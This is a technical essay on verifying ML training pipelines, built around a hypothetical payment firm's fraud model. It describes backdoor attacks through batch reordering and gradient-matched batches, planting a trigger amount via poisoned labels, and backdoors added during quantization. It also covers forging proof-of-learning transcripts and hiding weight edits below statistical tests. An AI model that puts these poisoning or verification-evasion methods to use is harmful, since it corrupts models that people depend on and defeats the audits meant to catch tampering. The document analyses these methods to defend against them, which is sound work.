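On CIFAR-10, a common set of small photographs in ten categories, a normally trained classifier reached a test accuracy of 90.5%. When an attacker changed only the order of whole batches, accuracy fell to between 78% and 80%. When the attacker also regrouped the images into different batches, accuracy never exceeded 31%, and the best results came from the first pass, before the attack began. Reordering whole batches had almost no effect on a classifier of news articles.

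The payment firm's release rule would catch such a drop, so the researchers' backdoor attack is more worrying. SGD changes the weights according to the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the error would change with each weight. The attacker first computes the gradient that a batch of poisoned images would produce. Then they search the genuine images for a batch with nearly the same gradient:

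gradient of the chosen genuine batch ≈ gradient of the poisoned batch

The genuine batch then changes the weights much as the poisoned batch would have, although every image and label in it is correct. The researchers drew 300 random batches and used the one whose gradient was closest to the poisoned batch's.

When the trigger was a flag-like pattern and the attacker had access to the model during training, the backdoor worked on 91% of test images on average. Without that access, the average was between 49% and 68%, depending on the batch size. Accuracy on normal images was 78.5% in the most successful case, compared with 79.6% for clean training, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. A trigger of nine white lines worked on at most 34% of images.

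To plant the backdoor, the attacker must reorder the training images and also choose some to use extra times. Both triggers altered about 30% of the image, and the researchers didn't test tables of payments, so it is unclear whether this method could plant a trigger for €417.93.

A digest of the snapshot can't reveal either attack, since the stored rows are unchanged. Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry adds up the digests of the rows that the job reads, so it could detect extra copies but not a new order. To check the order without retraining, the job could log the row IDs in each batch, and the firm could compare them with the order it recomputes from the seed. But a tampered job could log a false order, and then only a rerun would show that the logged order doesn't produce the recorded weights.

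Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness in their sampling came from. Otherwise, an attacker could try thousands of valid seeds and keep the most harmful one. At the payment firm, the scheduler could draw the seed and record it before the training job starts, which would also stop a researcher from choosing a seed that happens to give good results.

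### Keeping snapshots and deleting personal data

Reproducing a model exactly requires the same training rows, and many of those rows contain personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, and people can often demand deletion. Other laws require payment firms to keep some records for years, but those laws don't automatically justify keeping hundreds of training snapshots as well.

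Suppose the firm deletes a cardholder's 40 payments from the snapshot at the cardholder's request. A rerun would use 1,999,960 rows, so the batches would differ and the weights would no longer match. The firm could keep the digests of the deleted rows and still check the remaining ones against the snapshot's root digest. But someone who knows the shop and the date of a deleted payment could work out the amount by computing the digest for each possible amount until one matches. To prevent this, the firm would have to mix a separate random secret into each row's digest from the start and delete the secret along with the row.

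Removing names and card numbers before training reduces the risk, and a fraud model rarely needs names. This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because the exact time, amount and shop may still identify the customer. The firm could also encrypt each cardholder's rows with a separate key and destroy that key on request. This makes deletion practical across many snapshots, but the firm can no longer repeat the original training run, just as if it had deleted the rows themselves.

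Storage cost is a smaller obstacle. With 40 features of 4 bytes each, a snapshot of 2,000,000 rows takes 320 megabytes, and a year of daily snapshots takes about 117 gigabytes. Deciding how long to keep them is harder. An independent team could rerun each promoted version within 30 days and sign the result, after which the firm could delete the snapshot. The signed result would preserve evidence that the record was accurate, but the deletion may destroy rows needed to investigate an attack. Cardholders can take months to dispute a payment, so poisoned labels may come to light only after 30 days.

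A sensible compromise is for the payment firm to rerun early and then keep the snapshot for a fixed period, perhaps six months, with access tightly restricted. The firm would accept that deletion requests make some later reruns impossible. Gensyn could publish its whole pretraining dataset so that anyone can check its model. The payment firm can't publish its customers' payments, so outsiders would have to trust an auditor who has access.

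### Rebuilding quantized models

Checking a quantized model doesn't require retaining the training data. Quantization compresses a finished model by storing its weights with fewer bits. A common method divides the weights into blocks and gives each block a scale. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.0437 is stored as the code 4, which the program later reads as 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. With 4 bits per code instead of the usual 16 per weight, the file shrinks to a little over a quarter of its original size.

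The conversion program searches for the scale that causes the least error in each block. It may also use an importance matrix, a file of statistics that shows which weights matter most when the model processes sample text. Small rounding differences during the search can change the scale and therefore the codes.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether outsiders could rebuild quantized language models from what their publishers disclose. In August 2026, they checked the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a file format used by llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers. Two contained no weights. In the other 198, neither the files nor their descriptions recorded the conversion program's build environment (compiler, processor type and rounding settings). Only 19 descriptions named the llama.cpp release.

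The score of 0 out of 198 measures disclosure, not whether a rebuild is possible. It is zero partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment, which left the files little chance of passing. By the researchers' more generous count, the original weights and any importance matrix were available for 148 of the repositories. By guessing the missing settings, someone could already rebuild at least three of the 198 files exactly.

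Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories to find out what was missing. The repositories contained versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and all came from one publisher, which discloses more than most. Using only the descriptions, the researchers rebuilt one of the eight files. The descriptions named the compression method only in general terms and omitted the precision of each part of the model, which the researchers then read from the published files. They also had to control whether the conversion program multiplied and added in one step or two.

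With both details, the researchers rebuilt seven of the eight files exactly on x86 processors, the type in most servers, and five on arm64, the type in Apple's recent computers. Two of the three arm64 failures had the same weights as the published files but stored some zeros with different codes. The third failed on both types of processor. It came from an older release of llama.cpp that adapted to the computer that built it, and none of the six configurations the researchers tried reproduced the file.

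Publishers could record the settings with little effort. In a separate test, one compiler setting made x86 and arm64 results match for all four compression types, and perplexity rose by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. As of September 2026, llama.cpp's developers had not adopted a proposal to make this setting the default. Publishers also need to supply the importance matrix. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly, and using it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (blocks of weights).

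To verify that a quantized file came from the original weights, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the bytes, even if the file is signed. The signature proves only who published the file, and that is usually not the original developer. A dishonest publisher could download signed weights, add a backdoor during conversion and sign the result, and both signatures would be valid. The publisher could even sign a false statement that the file was converted from weights with the original's digest.

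If honest rebuilds differ because nobody recorded the settings, a checker might accept a file that is statistically close enough. Liu and Tsai tested this approach by counting the weights that differed noticeably between two files and measuring the largest difference. The method could detect random changes once they affected 0.02% to 0.2% of the weights, depending on what the checker knew about the build. In a model with 1.1 billion such weights, an attacker could therefore hide up to about 2 million small random changes.

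A targeted edit needed far fewer changes. The researchers slightly changed the numbers that represent a single word, so that the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The edit worked on two of three prompts. Every change was too small to trigger any of their statistical tests, but an exact comparison catches even one such change if the settings guarantee a unique result.

An exact rebuild can't reveal a problem in the original weights. Liu and Tsai cite attacks in which the developer prepares a model that behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization. Quantizing such a model without tampering produces the harmful file, and every rebuild matches it.

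## The case for checking a training run by replaying it

Rebuilding a quantized file can show that it came from certain weights, but someone has to repeat the training to find out where those weights came from.

A signed record contains what its signer claims happened during training, and a replay tests that claim. The auditor doesn't have to know the trigger or even suspect a backdoor, because relabelling a single row is normally enough to change the digest of the trained weights. An attacker who steals the signing key can sign poisoned weights and a clean record, but training on the recorded inputs won't produce those weights.

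Replay also works for custom code, which AIBoMGen bans. An auditor can replay any script afterwards if its results are repeatable.

The payment firm can replay its entire training run, which takes 70 minutes, from 02:00 to 03:10. A second machine with different administrators could repeat it by 04:20, and a promotion gate could then compare the digests before the serving program loads the model at 06:00. A developer who trains for months on thousands of processors has to check parts of the run instead.

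### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to check parts of a run. They wanted to help owners prove that a stolen model was theirs and to help developers check work done on other people's computers. The method works as follows:

1. The trainer saves a checkpoint of the weights every k steps (one step per batch).
2. For every step, the trainer also records the settings, the row numbers in the batch and a digest of those rows.
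3. The trainer encrypts this proof for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
4. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look like random numbers from the stated distribution.
5. For each pass through the data, the verifier finds the neighbouring checkpoints between which the weights moved furthest.
6. The verifier loads the earlier checkpoint of each such pair, repeats the k steps on the recorded rows, and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

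If W is the checkpoint in the proof and W′ is the verifier's result, the segment passes when:

distance(W, W′) ≤ δ

The tolerance δ allows for rounding differences between processors. The test of the starting weights is meant to prevent a thief from presenting a stolen model as a lucky random start and training it for a few more steps. On average, a small image classifier failed this test after seven training steps, and a larger one failed after one. A developer who starts from someone else's pretrained weights must also supply a proof for those weights.

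To see how large δ had to be, Jia and colleagues trained both classifiers for 200 passes of 390 steps each. They scaled distances so that 1 was the gap between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the small classifier's whole run with the same starting weights and batches gave an error of 0.955, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. A deterministic mode reduced the small classifier's error to 0.569 but didn't help the larger one.

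Verifiers have to replay short segments of training, with the tolerance δ set above the ordinary noise and well below 1. Saving a checkpoint about once per pass through the training data kept the error low enough, and many developers already do that, so the proof needs little extra storage.

The verifier needs to see the data. If each check covers a tenth of a pass and the verifier makes one check in each of 200 passes, the chance that it never sees a given row is 0.9^200, which is practically zero. A company with private data would therefore show the verifier nearly all of it.

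### Why a tolerance lets forged proofs through

Later that year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed how to forge a proof using fewer resources than training takes. The attacker has a model's final weights and training data, and can alter the data.

In one version of the attack, the forger first invents the starting weights. They draw random numbers from the required distribution and put the largest where the final model has its largest weight, the second largest where it has its second largest, and so on. The numbers pass the statistical test because they come from that distribution, but their arrangement puts them close to the finished model.

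Next, the forger invents a short series of checkpoints between start and finish, each less than δ from the one before. Finally, they take genuine training rows and change the inputs slightly until training on them barely moves the weights.

Suppose δ is 0.10 and the invented checkpoints are 0.08 apart. A replay that hardly moves from the first checkpoint ends about 0.08 from the second, which is within δ, so the verifier accepts it. If the verifier required identical bytes, training on the altered rows would have to bring every weight to its exact value in the second checkpoint.

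In most of the settings that Zhang and colleagues tried, forged proofs took fewer resources to produce than honest ones and had smaller errors. But they say the attack depends on being able to alter the data. Proof-of-learning includes digests of the rows, but the trainer publishes them with the finished proof, so a forger can alter the rows before computing the digests. A digest of the payment firm's 02:00 snapshot, stored where the training job can't change it, would prevent this.

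In 2022, Congyu Fang and colleagues, including all seven inventors of proof-of-learning, published *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They found that the earlier forgeries were hard to reproduce or failed against stricter settings, then devised ones that needed less computation and worked across many settings. In one, the forger computes the largest weight updates honestly and invents the rest, because the verifier checks only the largest. They concluded that nobody could prove such a check secure without a better understanding of how training behaves.

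These forgers want credit for training they didn't do. Someone who has poisoned a model could exploit the same weakness to hide the poisoning, by training on one dataset and presenting a proof that lists another.

### Which data did the model learn from?

Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a scheme called proof of training data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The trainer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, its order, the code and the checkpoints. The trainer must also commit to the random seed in advance, which rules out invented starting weights.

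Their other main check relies on the fact that, shortly after a training step, a model predicts the examples it has just learned from better than similar examples it hasn't seen. Suppose a developer trained on 1,000 poisoned documents and listed 1,000 clean ones in their place. The next checkpoint won't predict the clean documents unusually well, as it would if the model had just trained on them. The verifier only has to run the checkpoint on the documents, which takes much less compute than training. In the researchers' experiments, their checks caught all the attacks then known against proof-of-learning.

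This check is good at finding listed data that the developer left out, but much weaker at detecting small additions. If the developer used every listed document and 250 unlisted ones, all the listed documents would still show the expected effect. Donaghy and colleagues make a similar criticism of both schemes, which they think could miss a backdoor because planting one takes so few examples.

Data forging is another way to produce a false transcript. It replaces a batch with different rows that have nearly the same gradient, as in Shumailov and colleagues' backdoor attack. Other researchers argued in 2022 that a company could use forging to deny having trained on somebody's data.

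Mohamed Suliman and colleagues tested that idea in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) and were sceptical. With existing methods, the forged gradients differed from the real ones by much more than hardware noise would explain, so a verifier with a well-chosen tolerance could detect them. In theory, many different batches can have exactly the same gradient, but the researchers found it hard to construct a matching batch from valid inputs, such as images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 255. This suggests that forging gets harder as the tolerance shrinks, though it doesn't prove that nobody can construct such a batch.

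### Open-1B: slow training, exact replay

For its 1.61-billion-parameter language model Open-1B, Gensyn removed the tolerance. Donaghy and colleagues trained the model on 400 billion tokens with 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, completing 80,957 steps in 29.5 days. Gensyn published the dataset, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a digest of the model's state after each step.

An auditor starts from a checkpoint and recreates the next batches from the seed. One computer then does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn. It adds their gradients in the same order as the cluster did, updates the weights and compares the digest with the published one. The software runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple's processors, and x86 and ARM processors, and it should give identical bytes on all of them.

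The paper gives no audit time, but the training times allow a rough estimate. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 GPUs, or about 22 minutes on a single H100. To check a step halfway between two checkpoints, the auditor also has to replay the 50 steps before it. A full segment of 100 steps would take about 37 hours, and the whole run more than three and a half years. Most home computers would be much slower. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check different steps, so coverage depends on how many take part and whether they report honestly.

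Storage is a smaller burden. Each parameter needs 2 bytes for its weight and 8 for the optimizer's two running averages, so a checkpoint takes about 16 gigabytes. The 810 or so checkpoints add up to about 13 terabytes.

Exact reproducibility made Gensyn's training 6.7 times slower. With a digest at every step, as in the real run, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens a second, compared with 1,136,000 for optimized PyTorch on the same machines. Gensyn's summary gives a fivefold slowdown because it leaves out the digests, which took about 6 seconds per step. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of that time by computing the digests on the GPUs.

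The model is also weaker than it could have been. To save time, Gensyn used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the training, and the model's predictions were measurably worse than those of a 16-bit version trained with the same recipe. Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B, an open model trained on ten times as much text, averages 31.9.

Everyone who wrote the paper works at Gensyn, and the library that makes the results identical is the company's proprietary product. If that library had a hidden fault, the training and every audit would share it, and the digests would still match. An independent version of the library would make the audits more convincing.

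### Hawkeye: fast training, slow replay

With Hawkeye, a system by Badash and colleagues, the developer instead trains at full speed on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs and only has to say which type. The auditor then imitates that GPU's arithmetic, including its rounding, on a CPU.

NVIDIA doesn't fully document this arithmetic, so the researchers worked it out from small calculations. In one test, they had the GPU add 1, −1 and a tiny third number. On NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, 2^−24 survived and 2^−25 disappeared, which showed how many digits the chip keeps while adding. Other tests showed that Ampere chips add products in two groups of eight, while the newer Hopper chips add all sixteen at once and keep one more binary digit. Both cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

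The imitation matched the real chips bit for bit in 100,000 random multiplications of 16×16 matrices, and also when multiplying much larger matrices. But it is very slow, taking between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4096×4096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. A typical Open-1B step would then involve about as much arithmetic as 220,000 of these large multiplications, so replaying a comparable step with Hawkeye would take that processor about four months. The researchers point out that an auditor has to repeat a calculation only once, and they haven't yet optimized the program or written a GPU version. For now, Hawkeye could check selected multiplications but not whole training steps of that size.

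Hawkeye also can't yet replay a complete model. It doesn't cover attention, a central operation in language models, and the researchers leave building Hawkeye into a model for later. The researchers, two from Stanford University and two from Pearl Research Labs, have published the code.

### How many segments to replay

If an auditor can't replay the whole run, the chance of catching an attack depends on how many segments the attacker altered. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, the attacker altered 10, and the auditor replays 300 chosen at random. The chance that the first altered segment is among the 700 unchecked ones is 700/1000. If it is, the chance for the second is 699/999, and so on. The chance of missing all ten is:

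700/1000 × 699/999 × … × 691/991 ≈ 0.028

The auditor has about a 97% chance of finding at least one altered segment, but only a 30% chance if the attacker altered just one.

| Altered segments out of 1,000 | Replay 100 | Replay 300 | Replay 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% | 97% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% | over 99.99% |

These figures hold if every altered segment fails its replay, which is a reasonable assumption for exact comparison, and if the trainer finalized the record before the auditor chose the segments. A trainer who knew in advance which segments would be checked could compute those honestly and cheat in the others.

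Random sampling works well against a trainer who cheats throughout the run, because many segments are then altered. A backdoor is harder to catch. A segment of 100 typical Open-1B steps covers about 472 million tokens, while the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used contain only 420,000. An attacker could put all the poison into one segment and train honestly from there on. The later segments would pass because each replay starts from the checkpoint it receives, even if that checkpoint is already poisoned.

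Concentrating the poison has drawbacks for the attacker. Souly and colleagues found that a model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, and that backdoors weakened during later clean training. The attacker would probably choose a segment near the end, so auditors should always replay the last few segments and a random sample of the others. But to have a 95% chance of finding a single altered segment in the middle, they would have to replay 95% of the run.

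### Letting unusual steps guide the sample

An auditor might improve these odds by checking the parts of the run where something unusual happened. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested this in *REPLAYAUDIT* for the case where a company pays someone else to fine-tune a language model.

Training used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. For each step, the provider records digests of the batch and of the model's state before and after, and reports the loss (the model's error on the batch) and the size of the change to the weights. It saves a full checkpoint every five steps. The auditor chooses which steps to replay only after the provider has sealed the records with a digest that covers all of them.

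The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual their reported figures are. Suppose a run has 200 steps and the auditor has time to check ten. The auditor picks eight at random from the 30 most unusual steps (the top 15%), then two at random from the 192 steps not yet picked. If the provider used the wrong learning rate in five steps and three of them are among the 30, the auditor has a 64% chance of picking at least one of the five, compared with 23% if all ten were picked at random from the whole run. If none of the five is among the 30, the chance drops to 5%.

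In the experiments, wrong learning rates stood out, but skipped updates mostly didn't. Xia and colleagues calculated how many steps an auditor would have to pick for a 90% chance of including a bad one. They then timed audits of that size on an honest 100-step run, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an A100 GPU.

| What the provider did wrong | Steps to pick at random | Steps to pick by ranking | Time, random | Time, ranking |
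|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrupled the learning rate in 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s |
| Quadrupled the learning rate in 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s |
| Skipped the update in 5 steps | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s |

Checking fewer steps reduces the time proportionally less, partly because checking one step can mean replaying several before it. The savings are also hard to obtain in practice. The researchers calculated the numbers of steps using their knowledge of the attack, which a real auditor wouldn't have. A dishonest provider could also smooth out the figures for the bad steps, since it writes the reports. A replay would expose the false figures only if the auditor happened to pick one of those steps.

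The experiments didn't test whether the ranking finds poisoned rows. A few relabelled examples in a batch would probably leave a much fainter trace than a quadrupled learning rate, so an auditor worried about backdoors has little reason to prefer the ranking to a random choice.

The replay worked well. In a 100-step run on a model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers planted a false loss, a false figure for the size of a weight change, and a skipped update. A random audit of ten steps stopped at the eighth, where the provider had reported a change of 0 and the replay gave 0.085. On an NVIDIA RTX 6000D, the audit took about 145 seconds and the training took 363. Separate checks targeting the other two faults also found them. Across models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly.

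This exactness requires the same type of GPU and the same software on both sides, but it adds much less overhead than Gensyn's approach. The deterministic operations and the records together slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, with larger slowdowns for longer texts. The records accounted for less than one percentage point of that. Each checkpoint took about 61 megabytes because LoRA trains so few weights. A developer who trained all 7 billion weights in the same format as Open-1B would need about 70 gigabytes per checkpoint.

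### Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

In all these schemes, the auditor has to see the data and the model. The payment firm couldn't give its customers' payment records to volunteers, and most language-model companies keep their weights secret. Two other methods can check training without disclosing the data or the model.

Trusted hardware isolates a program from the rest of the computer and signs a digest of it with a key built into the chip. If the payment firm's training ran on such a chip, the risk officer could learn which script had run by verifying the signature, without repeating the training.

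Several server processors and NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs support confidential computing. In 2024, Phala Network, a company that sells services based on the technology, found that it slowed typical language-model queries on an H100 by less than 7%. Training on many GPUs may slow down more because the machines constantly exchange data that they would have to encrypt.

Whoever verifies the signature has to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has extracted the key. That is a strong assumption when the suspect owns the computer. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a dishonest cloud provider or administrator would have. An attacker could use a stolen key to sign a false claim that the approved script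 had run.

A cryptographic proof of training is a short mathematical proof, produced by the trainer's computer, that the weights resulted from the agreed calculation on data with a given digest. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing else about the data or the weights. The proof doesn't depend on a chip, and forging it would mean breaking the underlying cryptography.

The trainer does almost all of the work. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, a proof system that they tested on an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Verifying a proof took 130 milliseconds, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step on 16 images. The payment firm's 40-megabyte model also has about 10 million parameters if each takes 4 bytes. One pass through the firm's 2,000,000 rows in batches of 16 would take 125,000 steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving one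 night's model would take more than three and a half years.

Newer proof systems for fine-tuning are faster but still impractical for long runs. Xia and colleagues cite VeriLoRA (2026), whose developers report 122 to 249 seconds per step. In Xia and colleagues' own experiments, a deterministic training step on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 seconds. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is crude, but it suggests that proving a step takes dozens of times as long as computing it. A company that must keep its data secret might accept the extra time for a short fine-tuning run.

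AFTUNE, another 2026 system that Xia and colleagues describe, combines the methods by using trusted hardware to recompute a sample of the training steps. The auditor has to trust the hardware, but the trainer avoids having to produce a cryptographic proof.

### Poisoned inputs give a perfect match

Like a signed record, replay can expose only departures from the recorded inputs. After the false backfill of 3 September, a second machine would reproduce the payment firm's poisoned model exactly. Trusted hardware would sign the digest of the approved script, and a cryptographic proof would be valid, because the script did run on that data.

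The same is true of poisoned code. If an attacker got a malicious library into the firm's packaged system and the record includes its digest, the auditor will run the same library and get the same backdoor. To avoid this, the auditor would have to build the system independently from source code that someone has reviewed.

Xia and colleagues say their system doesn't cover poisoned data that the provider has honestly recorded. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases, though it establishes which data they could have come from. About 80% of Open-1B's training data came from the web, and Gensyn relied mainly on filtering by the original datasets' makers. If someone had planted 250 poisoned pages that got through those filters, Open-1B could have learned from them, and every volunteer's replay would still match.

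## Which control stops which attack

If replaying a training job produces the same model, that rules out tampering with the job but not poisoned training data. Inspection, restricted access and signed provenance miss other attacks. The table below compares the four controls on eight attacks against the payment firm's fraud model.

A control prevents an attack if it blocks the attacker's change or makes the next program reject the changed data or file. It detects an attack if it produces a warning, which protects customers only if the release is held until the control has run. It helps trace an attack if its records are useful after somebody has found the problem another way.

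| Attack | Inspection | Restricted access | Signed provenance | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned outside source | Detects, if crude | Does nothing | Helps trace | Does nothing |
| Feature changed before the snapshot | Detects | Prevents | Helps trace | Does nothing |
| Data changed after approval | Detects, if crude | Prevents | Prevents | Detects |
| Tampered training job | Detects, if crude | Prevents | Helps trace | Detects |
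| File replaced after evaluation | Does nothing | Prevents | Prevents | Detects |
| Production alias moved to an old version | Does nothing | Prevents | Prevents | Does nothing |
| Altered conversion | Detects, if crude | Prevents | Helps trace | Detects |
| Dishonest approver | Detects, if crude | Prevents | Helps trace | Does nothing |

None of the four controls prevents poisoning through an outside source, the only attack in the table that needs no access to the firm's systems.

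### Cells that depend on assumptions

Restricted access has the most "prevents" entries, but they are also the most fragile. All seven hold only if the permission checks work and the attacker's job doesn't require the restricted permission. Permission checks can fail, as when CVE-2026-2651 let ordinary MLflow users overwrite other people's models. An engineer whose job includes running backfills can falsify the chargeback count, so the entry against that engineer should be "does nothing". The entry for a dishonest approver holds only if a second approver checks the change independently.

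Inspection would reveal a large general drop in performance but probably not 250 rows that teach the model to accept payments of €417.93. A false backfill is easier to detect, by comparing it with the log of live scoring or recomputing the values from the raw records.

Inspection doesn't detect a replaced file because the evaluator tested the original. It also doesn't detect a moved alias because version 180 passed its tests when it was new. The firm could retest the model in production every morning on recent frauds, which would expose an outdated model but probably not one with a hidden trigger.

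Signed provenance prevents a moved alias only if the release script also signs a statement naming the current version. For a tampered job, the entry improves to "prevents" if the attacker changed the recorded script and a promotion gate rejects unreviewed code. If the attacker instead hid the change in a library the firm had already approved, the record only helps find the runs that used that library.

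For replaced files, OWASP recommends the simpler check of storing a checksum of the approved weights after training and checking the file against it before deployment. This works as well as a signature if the attacker can't replace the checksum.

The entries in the replay column hold only if a rerun without tampering produces identical bytes. They also depend on when the firm compares digests. If it does so when the replay ends at 04:20, it misses a file that someone replaces at 05:30, so the serving program has to compare the digest of the file it loads with the digest from the replay.

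Replay does not detect a changed feature if it starts from the finished snapshot. A longer replay that starts from the raw records and recomputes every feature with the reviewed code would expose the false backfill. For a converted model, replay works only if somebody recorded the conversion settings.

### What would settle the disagreements

Supporters and critics of inspection disagree about whether a careful defender can recognise poison. Filters with no inside knowledge found every example in the "BadMagick" dataset, but a language-model judge missed almost all of the poisoned answers from Phantom Transfer, even with a description of it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, urges developers to filter out malicious data but concedes that this is "a best-effort endeavor".

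A blind trial could show how well inspection catches poisoned data. One team would poison some of 20 datasets. A second team, which knew nothing about the attack, would try to identify those datasets and remove the bad rows without losing much clean data. If the second team succeeded against small amounts of innocent-looking poison, the case for inspection would be much stronger. That case would weaken if someone made Phantom Transfer work by poisoning 1% of a dataset, because outsiders could then use the attack too.

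People who favour restricted access think a firm can divide its permissions so that no employee can do serious harm alone. Sceptics reply that some employees will always need access to maintain the training script and label the frauds. The ByteDance case can't settle this because the company never disclosed which rights its intern had. Detailed reports on a few dozen insider attacks would help if they showed whether the culprits' jobs required the rights they misused. If most didn't, tighter permissions would have stopped most of the attacks.

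A firm can also test its reviewers. A trusted engineer hides a harmless but suspicious line in some proposed changes, and the firm counts how often reviewers approve those changes.

Advocates of signed provenance disagree about what makes a record complete. Vandendriessche and colleagues think a complete record requires a ban on custom training code, whereas SLSA allows any script as long as the platform protects the signing key. An auditor could measure completeness by taking 100 signed training records and trying to rebuild each model from its record and the stored inputs. Each failure would mean that the record was missing something or that the same arithmetic gave a different result when repeated. If 95 of the rebuilt models matched the originals, custom code would look much less dangerous. Liu and Tsai's attempt to rebuild quantized files from their publishers' descriptions comes closest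 to this test so far, but those descriptions were never meant to be complete records.

Exact replay requires a second training run, and making the results repeatable slows training. Suppose repeatable arithmetic makes the 70-minute run take 50% longer, the top of the range that Xia and colleagues measured when fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model. Training then takes 105 minutes and ends at 03:45, and a replay ends at 05:30, half an hour before the serving program loads the model. With Gensyn's slowdown of 6.7 times, training alone would last until almost 10:00.

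The firm might do better to spend the money on checking labels than on replaying training jobs, because no public case clearly shows an attacker who tampered with a training job and left the data and the records intact. One confirmed case would considerably strengthen the argument for replay, as would an inexpensive way to get identical results on different hardware.

### Tracing a poisoned delivery

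Suppose a supplier collects dispute records from small banks and sends them to the payment firm every week. On 20 June, one of the banks notices that 250 of its disputes never reached the firm. Somebody at the supplier had removed them from the 10 May delivery. All 250 concerned stolen-card payments of €417.93. Without the disputes, the firm has labelled these payments legitimate, and its chargeback counts for the merchants involved are too low.

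The firm now works forward from the delivery, using one record to find the next:

| Question | Record | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the file go? | Signed receipt with the file's digest | Raw dispute table, on 10 May |
| What did the firm compute from it? | Logs of the labelling and feature jobs | 250 labels, and the chargeback counts of 90 merchants |
| Which snapshots used the results? | Signed snapshot records | All 41 from 11 May to 20 June |
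| Which models trained on them? | Signed training records | Fraud versions 172 to 212, and the credit-limit model of 1 June |
| Which versions went live, and when? | Log of alias changes | 38 of the 41 fraud versions, and the hours each was in use |

The model that sets how long to hold back merchants' money last trained on 1 April, so it is clean. It will stay clean if the firm repairs the chargeback counts before the next training run on 1 July.

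The firm can't find all of the damage with these records. Since 11 May, the poisoned fraud model may have let through other stolen-card payments of €417.93, and some that nobody has disputed yet may already be in the training set as legitimate payments. They reached the firm directly from merchants, so tracing the supplier's file won't find them. Before it trains again, the firm has to search its scoring log for every payment of that amount and have analysts check them.

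### Rollback or retraining

The firm can restore an older model within minutes. The newest clean one is version 171, which was trained at 02:00 on 10 May, hours before the delivery arrived. But the release script's emergency rule lets one engineer acting alone restore only versions from the past week, all of which are poisoned, so restoring version 171 requires two approvers.

An old model misses new kinds of fraud. Suppose version 171 catches 84% of recent known frauds and version 212 catches 91%. If thieves attempt 1,000 frauds a day, the firm will miss another 70 a day by rolling back to version 171.

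Retraining gives a better model but takes longer. The firm has to restore the 250 disputes, recompute the labels and counts, check the other €417.93 payments, train for 70 minutes and test the result. If this takes six hours, running version 171 in the meantime lets through about 18 extra frauds. Leaving the backdoor open is worse because thieves can use it as often as they like, so the firm should roll back at once and retrain the same day.

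The firm could instead keep version 212 and block all payments of €417.93 by hand. This is even faster, but it leaves the effect of the false chargeback counts in the model, and it works only if the attacker planted nothing else.

Fixing the credit-limit model is less urgent. The firm can restore the 1 May version, which is only one monthly update behind, and retrain when the data is clean.

A language-model developer can't retrain in a day, but saved checkpoints may reduce the work. Training Gensyn's Open-1B took 80,957 steps over 29.5 days. If a supplier's poisoned documents had first appeared at step 60,000, Gensyn could have removed them, restarted from the last checkpoint before that step, and repeated about a quarter of the run, or roughly eight days. If the documents had been scattered through the data from the start, it would have had to repeat the whole run.

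Corrective fine-tuning is cheaper than either, but the developer has to know what the attacker planted, and a bad delivery may not reveal that.

### A missing link, or no clean version

Each missing training record adds to the number of models the firm has to treat as suspect. Suppose 12 models can read the chargeback counts. With complete records, the firm knows which two it has to retrain. If the training scripts read the offline files directly and nobody logged which columns they used, the firm has to treat all 12 as suspect.

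A gap in the provenance records is worse when it is nearer the source. If the firm merged the supplier's files into the dispute table without recording which file each row came from, it can't separate the 10 May delivery from the others. It then has to check every dispute the supplier ever sent against the banks' own records.

An exact rerun can sometimes replace a lost record. Suppose the firm isn't sure which snapshot it used to train the credit-limit model of 1 June, but it still has the snapshots, the script and the settings. It can train on each likely snapshot, and if one run reproduces the model byte for byte, the firm has found the right snapshot.

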